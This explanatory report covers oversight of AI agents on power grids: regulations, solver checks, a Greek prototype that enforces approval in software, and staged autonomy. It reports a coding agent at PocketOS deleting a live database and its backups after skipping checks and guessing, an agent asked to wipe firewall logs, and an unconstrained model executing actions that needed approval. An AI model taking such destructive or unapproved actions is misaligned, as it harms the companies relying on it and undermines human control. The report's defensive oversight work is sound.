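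| Stage | Keep | Check before going on |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | Search terms and dates, every source retrieved, and the passage behind each claim | A person has opened the passages behind the main claims. A separate search has looked for contrary results and for the same idea under other names. |
| Experiment | A dated plan with the datasets, the main measure and the result that would count as support; every instruction from a person; a log of all experiments, including crashes | Separate software holds the test data. The agent used the supplied data in full. Competing methods received the same tuning as the new one. |
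| Analysis | Every analysis the agent ran, with its result, and the seeds | The main analysis is the one in the plan, or the paper explains the change. The result holds with at least three seeds and under other reasonable analyses. |
| Paper | Result files, code, model and software versions, drafts, and a list of who did what | Software has copied each number and figure from the result files. The paper gives the total number of experiments and mentions conflicting evidence. A named person has compared the methods section with the code and will answer questions about it. |

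## Setting the standard for infrastructure

The closer an agent works to the equipment, the less time people have to understand what it is about to do. A chemist can wait for another laboratory to repeat an experiment before relying on it, but a grid operator with an overheating line may have only minutes. A wrong switching order can black out a suburb before anyone has read an explanation.

### From the office network to the circuit breaker

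Operational technology (OT) is the computing equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the systems that open circuit breakers or run the pumps at a waterworks. A mistake in OT can give someone an electric shock, which can't be undone the way an office can correct a bad database entry the next day.

Engineers often describe these systems with the Purdue model, whose levels run from 0 (the equipment itself) to 5 (the company's business network). The levels and AI uses in the table come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other agencies from the US and six other countries. The times are typical of power grids.

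| Level | On a power grid | Uses of AI | Time to understand an action | Form the explanation can take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5: business networks | Maintenance planning, trading, reports | Language models and agents that analyze data and improve business processes | Days to months | Reasons and sources that staff read before they decide |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Stored measurements and advice for a whole region | Predicting maintenance, recommendations to operators | Minutes to hours | A short account beside the proposal, with simulation results |
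| 2: local supervision | The SCADA system, which displays measurements and sends commands | Early warning of equipment faults | Seconds to minutes | One line that names the change and the limit at risk |
| 1: local controllers | Protective relays, voltage regulators | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads | Milliseconds to seconds | Limits that engineers justified beforehand, and records afterwards |
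| 0: field devices | Sensors, circuit breakers | A source of data for AI at other levels | None | Records afterwards |

Grid companies have used the approach in the lower rows for decades. A protective relay disconnects a short-circuited line in about a tenth of a second, without human approval. An engineer decided in advance that the relay should trip when the current exceeds, say, 1,200 amperes, and wrote down why. A recorder stores the current and the time the breaker opened. An investigator who compares the setting with the recording can tell whether the engineer chose the wrong limit or the relay malfunctioned.

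Level 2 is harder, because an operator has time to approve an action but perhaps not to understand it. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, since problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". It recommends using safety thresholds and readings from other sensors to determine when a person steps in. For passive systems, which only advise, it suggests putting the recommendations through the company's existing process for approving changes.

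### What the security agencies advise

CISA wants companies to log the inputs and outputs of AI components and to make AI decisions traceable for later investigation. The log should also identify the AI system separately from people and other machines. If a grid agent used the shift supervisor's account, the log would show its commands as hers, and she might have to prove that she never sent them.

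CISA recommends interpretable models where possible, but calls it an "open question" whether current explanation tools would be adequate for operational technology. It also suggests that operators request documentation of the AI's decision-making along with its output. A language model would provide this as written reasoning, which can be plausible but false. CISA also advises training staff to check AI output against other sensors or a voltage reading. This is more useful because those readings don't depend on the model.

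The same guidance says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Companies should also set thresholds at which a process goes back to ordinary automation or manual control.

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* deals with agents specifically. ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security center, wrote it with CISA and agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and NSA (2026) announced it on April 30. It is mainly about office systems and refers readers to CISA's principles for the governance of AI in OT. Its advice on transparency includes:

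- interpretability tools that show the reasoning behind an agent's decisions
- unified audit logs of everything that agents send each other
- isolation of agents so that they have no write access to logs
- human review of any request to delete a log
- alerts when an agent's actions differ from its stated intentions.

The request for interpretability tools is the vaguest item, because the agencies don't specify which tools to use, what they should detect or how accurate they must be. A vendor could claim to meet it with a screen that displays the agent's written reasoning. The last item is easier to test, since a program can compare a stated plan with the commands that followed.

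Denying agents all write access to logs is stricter than letting them add entries, and it means the software that executes the agent's commands has to write the log. The agencies illustrate the danger of write access with an agent that has permission to change files on every company device. When someone asks it to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", it does both.

ASD's ACSC and its partners also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, an agent could summarize maintenance reports but not switch a high-voltage line. Neither document is binding. CISA describes all action under its principles as voluntary, and the NSA only encourages organizations to adopt the later advice.

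### Rules that already bind operators

Article 86 of the AI Act gives households no right to an explanation from a grid company, so explanations of an agent's decisions go mostly to regulators and accident investigators. Their binding rules were mostly written before AI agents existed, and deal more with people, equipment settings and data recorders than with explanations.

In the United States and much of Canada, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory grid standards, including a requirement for certified operators in control rooms. When the flow of power exceeds one of the limits that protect a whole region, operators have at most 30 minutes to bring it back under the limit, so they cannot use an explanation that takes an hour to read.

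NERC also requires fault recorders at important substations to keep time to within two milliseconds. After the 2003 blackout in the northeastern US and Canada, investigators had to line up thousands of events from recorders whose clocks were not synchronized. An agent's log should therefore use the same time source as the recorders, so that investigators can tell whether a command came before or after a fault.

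HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a blog post by a training company, points out that NERC's cybersecurity standards were not written for AI that learns or updates often. The standards require companies to control changes to critical systems, which is difficult if a provider can replace the model overnight. They also require companies to keep certain security logs for only 90 days, and those logs record events such as logins, not an agent's reasons for proposing a switching operation. A company could follow these rules and still be unable to reconstruct an agent's decision.

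Nuclear rules are stricter about who may operate equipment. At conventional US reactors, only licensed operators may handle the controls, and other equipment that can affect the reactor's power may be operated only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. An AI agent could advise that operator, but the rule does not appear to let it adjust the reactor by itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 plan for AI sorts possible uses into levels, from giving people insight to acting without them.

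US rules for large aircraft come closest to a transparency standard. The crew's equipment must behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" and must allow the crew to intervene. A pilot must be able to tell what the software will do next, but doesn't have to understand its internals. Under the European aviation regulator's 2024 guidance on machine learning, an explanation should also have the right level of detail and arrive at the right time. Newer US airliners also record at least 88 kinds of measurement and keep the last 25 hours of data.

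Aviation also demands more evidence for software whose failure could cause a crash than for software whose failure would be a nuisance. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) proposes a similar graded system for agents. It also distinguishes explanations that someone can test from stories that rationalize an outcome afterwards. That distinction is especially useful on a power grid, where explanations can be tested against physics.

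### What a physics solver can check

A program called a power flow solver calculates how electricity will move through a grid. For each connection point $i$, usually called a bus, it has to satisfy

$$P_i = \sum_j V_i V_j \left(G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij} + B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}\right)$$

and a similar equation for reactive power, which supports the voltage. Here $P_i$ is the power entering the grid at bus $i$, $V_i$ and $V_j$ are voltages, $\theta_{ij}$ is the difference in phase angle between two buses, and $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ describe the lines. Once the solver has found the voltages and angles, it can calculate the load on every line. The result is the same however persuasively the agent argued for its proposal.

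Suppose a line has failed, line B is overheating, and the agent proposes to open one breaker and close another. The solver might return these results:

| Check | Before | After the switching |
|---|---|---|
| Load on line B | 112% of its limit | 86% |
| Load on line C | 64% | 91% |
| Lowest voltage, where 1 is normal | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Load on line D if line C then fails | 95% | 127% |

An operator who saw only the first three rows would probably approve the switching. The last row shows that it removes one overload but leaves the grid unable to withstand the loss of line C. Operators call this an N-1 test, because the grid must keep working after losing any one of its $N$ parts. The screen should show the worst N-1 result whether or not the agent mentions it.

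An agent can also use the solver to correct itself. GridDebugAgent, from *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), works on simulated failures. In one example, it disconnects a line, runs the power flow, finds that the voltage is too high at two buses and lowers the generators' voltage settings. It can diagnose, repair and check repeatedly, whereas the comparison model proposes one repair, which is evaluated with a single power flow. Each round leaves a proposal and a result that an investigator can check by rerunning the calculation.

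RTE, the French transmission company, is building a multi-agent system for longer studies. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes how a planning agent breaks a request into steps and an expert approves the plan. Other agents then carry it out through 34 tools connected to RTE's simulator. The system can export the study as an ordinary Python script, so an engineer could repeat the calculation without a language model.

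The script would show what the simulator calculated, but not why the agent chose those scenarios and left out others. RTE's software also filters large results before passing them to the model. This is sensible because a model can't process every number from a national grid, but the log should keep both the full and the filtered results. Picault and Goubet have so far reported only preliminary tests, in which the agent completed an N-1 study on standard test networks and on grids of realistic size.

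### A control-room prototype in Greece

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested a control-room assistant much more thoroughly. It answers operators' questions using a simulated copy of the Greek transmission network. A layer of ordinary software between the language model and the simulation enforces four rules: the agent can use only nine approved tools, it can take only a limited number of steps, an operator must approve certain actions, and every number in the results must come from the tools or the validated request.

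The software enforces the last rule by barring the model from writing numbers. If the solver finds that the highest line load is 91%, for example, the software labels this result F1, and the model writes "F1" where the number belongs. The software then fills in the value. If the model writes a number itself, the software withholds the answer and shows a standard summary instead. This happened in 4 of 331 answers.

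Below each answer, the operator sees a list of the values with their units, times and the tool calls that produced them. A final line names the tool and the settings the agent used. If data are missing or implausible, the software adds a warning. If a simulation fails to find a solution, the software shows its result as "unavailable" rather than as zero problems.

When an action needs approval, the software creates a one-time token that covers only that user, session, tool and set of values. The token expires after five minutes by default. The operator has to confirm on screen, so a sentence such as "the supervisor has already agreed" can't serve as approval.

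The researchers ran 118 tasks five times each. The assistant completed 93.7% of the 590 runs correctly, and all four rules held every time. They also held in another 1,416 runs with four language models. When the researchers removed the software layer from one of these models, it carried out all 45 actions that should have needed approval, and only 39.2% of its answers had numbers that the tools supported. This is good evidence for enforcing such rules in software instead of writing them in a prompt.

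Because the tests found no rule violations, the usual statistical bound would put violations below about 0.2% of runs, but Mylonas and colleagues caution that repetitions of related tasks are not independent samples of live operation. Only 87 of the 118 requests had distinct wording. Nobody has proved the software layer correct either.

The remaining errors matter more to an operator. In 11 runs, the assistant chose the wrong source or settings. For example, it might report tomorrow's generation when asked for tomorrow's load. The number was real and correctly labeled, but it wasn't what the user had asked for. In three other runs, the user asked to simulate the loss of two lines and the assistant proposed simulating the loss of only one. The assistant waited for approval, as the rule required, but approving the proposal would have produced a reassuring result for the wrong event.

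The tests didn't measure how many of these mistakes a human operator would catch, because a program acted as the operator and approved the requests. The researchers plan a study with people. The actions that needed approval were also mild. One simulates line failures and the other two start forecasts, so the tests provide little evidence about approving a real switching order.

The simulation divides the country's total load equally among 20 points, although demand in Athens is not the same as on a small island. The solver can therefore calculate correctly for this simplified grid and still give wrong results for the real one. Before an operator relies on the simulation, the company has to compare the predicted voltages and line loads with measurements from the real grid and show the size of the difference on the screen.

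### What is in live use

*Grid-Mind*, another research agent, simulates the effect of connecting a new power plant. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes language-model agents for grid operation as still at an early stage. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, June 2026) presented a US national laboratory's tool for interpreting alarms. The tool runs on a local model so that it needn't send grid data to an outside provider.

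The clearest case of live use is at California's grid operator, California ISO. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that the operator uses several agents to review requests to take equipment out of service. Each night the agents analyze more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. Staff see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the decision. Latitude Media reports that the pilot began with months of listening sessions with more than 200 people at the company.

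| System | Work | Status | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California ISO's outage review | Checks planned outages and answers questions about procedures | Live | Recommendations; staff decide |
| RTE's study agent | Runs grid simulations | First version, preliminary tests | Simulated grids |
| Greek control-room assistant | Retrieves data, simulates failures, starts forecasts | Prototype | Simulations and forecasts |
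| GridDebugAgent | Repairs simulated failures | Research | Simulated grids |
| Grid-Mind | Studies new connections | Research | Simulations |
| US laboratory's alarm tool | Interprets alarms | Presented in June 2026; live use not established | Not established |

California's system prepares reports before the staff begin their day, so they have time to read any reasons it gives. But the evidence that it works well comes from Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built it. He reports how much time it saves, but not how often its agents miss a dangerous combination of outages. A buyer should ask for that miss rate and for the results of a test with planted errors.

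### Nine seconds at PocketOS

One of the best-documented data losses involving an AI agent happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses and kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to April 24, 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, reported that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds with one command.

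The agent had used an access token created for managing web addresses, but the token also allowed its holder to delete storage. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. Customers temporarily lost recent reservations, and staff rebuilt records from payment receipts and emails. Particle.news' *PocketOS Data Restored After AI Agent Wipe* reports that the data was later restored and that Railway introduced a 48-hour delay before deletions become permanent.

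When Crane asked the agent to explain, it listed the safety rules it had broken. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent said it had skipped basic checks, assumed the command affected a different environment, and guessed.

An investigator could use the log to test part of this "confession". If no step in the log looked up what the storage volume held, the agent did skip the check. The log could also show which token the agent used and what it wrote before the deletion, but not that a mistaken assumption caused the command.

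An engineer could test the cause by rerunning the agent in a restored copy of the environment, with and without a note that the volume held live data. But PocketOS didn't need to wait for the result to prevent a repeat. A token that couldn't delete storage, or a backup kept elsewhere, would have limited the damage whatever the model was doing.

The cause of an outage is hard to establish when the company keeps its records private. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service was down for 13 hours. As The Decoder reports, the Financial Times attributed this to an AI coding agent that had deleted and recreated a system. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role with overly broad permissions and said AI was not the cause. Both explanations could be true, since the agent could have done the damage by using those permissions. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon never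 published its internal report, so customers can't check either explanation.

### Three stages for a grid agent

ASD's ACSC recommends giving agents more autonomy in phases and taking it back after failures. For the grid agent, the company could use three stages: reading data, recommending actions, and acting within fixed limits. The numbers below are starting points that each company should adjust to its own grid.

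| Stage | Evidence required before it starts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Read only: the agent receives a copy of grid data and answers questions | The agent has its own identity and cannot write to the log. Engineers have reconstructed 50 runs from the log alone. Every number links to a measurement or a solver result, with its age. | A gap in the log, a number without a source, or any route by which the agent could send commands to the grid |
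| Recommend: operators see proposals and carry them out themselves | The agent has made proposals that operators didn't see for six months, including a seasonal peak. Engineers have counted its errors by type. Operators using it catch at least as many planted errors as those without it. | Operators miss more planted errors than before, a proposal can't be reconstructed, or the model changes without new tests |
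| Act within limits: separate software executes actions from a short list | Engineers have proved that the software rejects everything outside the limits. The solver's predictions match measurements. Every action on the list is reversible, and operators have practiced reversing it. | Any action outside the limits, an unexplained near miss, or a mismatch between the agent's log and the equipment's records |

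Before the second stage, the company should also limit the number of proposals per shift, to avoid approval fatigue.

The third stage replaces approval of each action with approval of the limits. For an action $a$ in grid state $x$, one such limit could be

$$\max_{k \in K} L(x, a, k) \le 90\%$$

Here $K$ contains the case with no further failure and one case for the loss of each line, and $L$ is the highest load on any line in a given case, as a percentage of that line's limit. For a grid with 46 lines, the solver has to check 47 cases. A similar rule could keep every voltage between 0.97 and 1.03 times its normal value.

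Suppose the voltage at one substation falls to 0.965, and the agent asks to switch on a capacitor bank, a device that raises voltage. The software confirms that this action is on the list, that the measurements are six seconds old, that the highest load would be 84% even after losing a line, and that all voltages would be within the limits. It then sends the command and records each check. If the measurements had been more than 30 seconds old, or the solver had found no solution, the software would have refused the request and alerted the operator.

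No operator reads an explanation before the capacitor switches on, but an investigator can later find out what the agent requested, which limits applied, who chose them and whether the software complied with them. Although the agent's reasons are useful for improving it, the safety of the action doesn't depend on them. This independence matters because even a long run of harmless proposals can't rule out a rare harmful one.

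A strong objection to the third stage is that ordinary voltage regulators already switch capacitor banks by rules that fit on a page. The company should first show that the agent does this better than a voltage regulator. Under the agencies' current advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, most grid companies should probably let agents only make recommendations, and only for decisions that leave time to check them.

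Software should withdraw the agent's permission to act as soon as it detects a breach, and a named manager should decide when to restore it. This works only if the operators can still do the job themselves, so the company should have each of them work regular shifts with the agent switched off.
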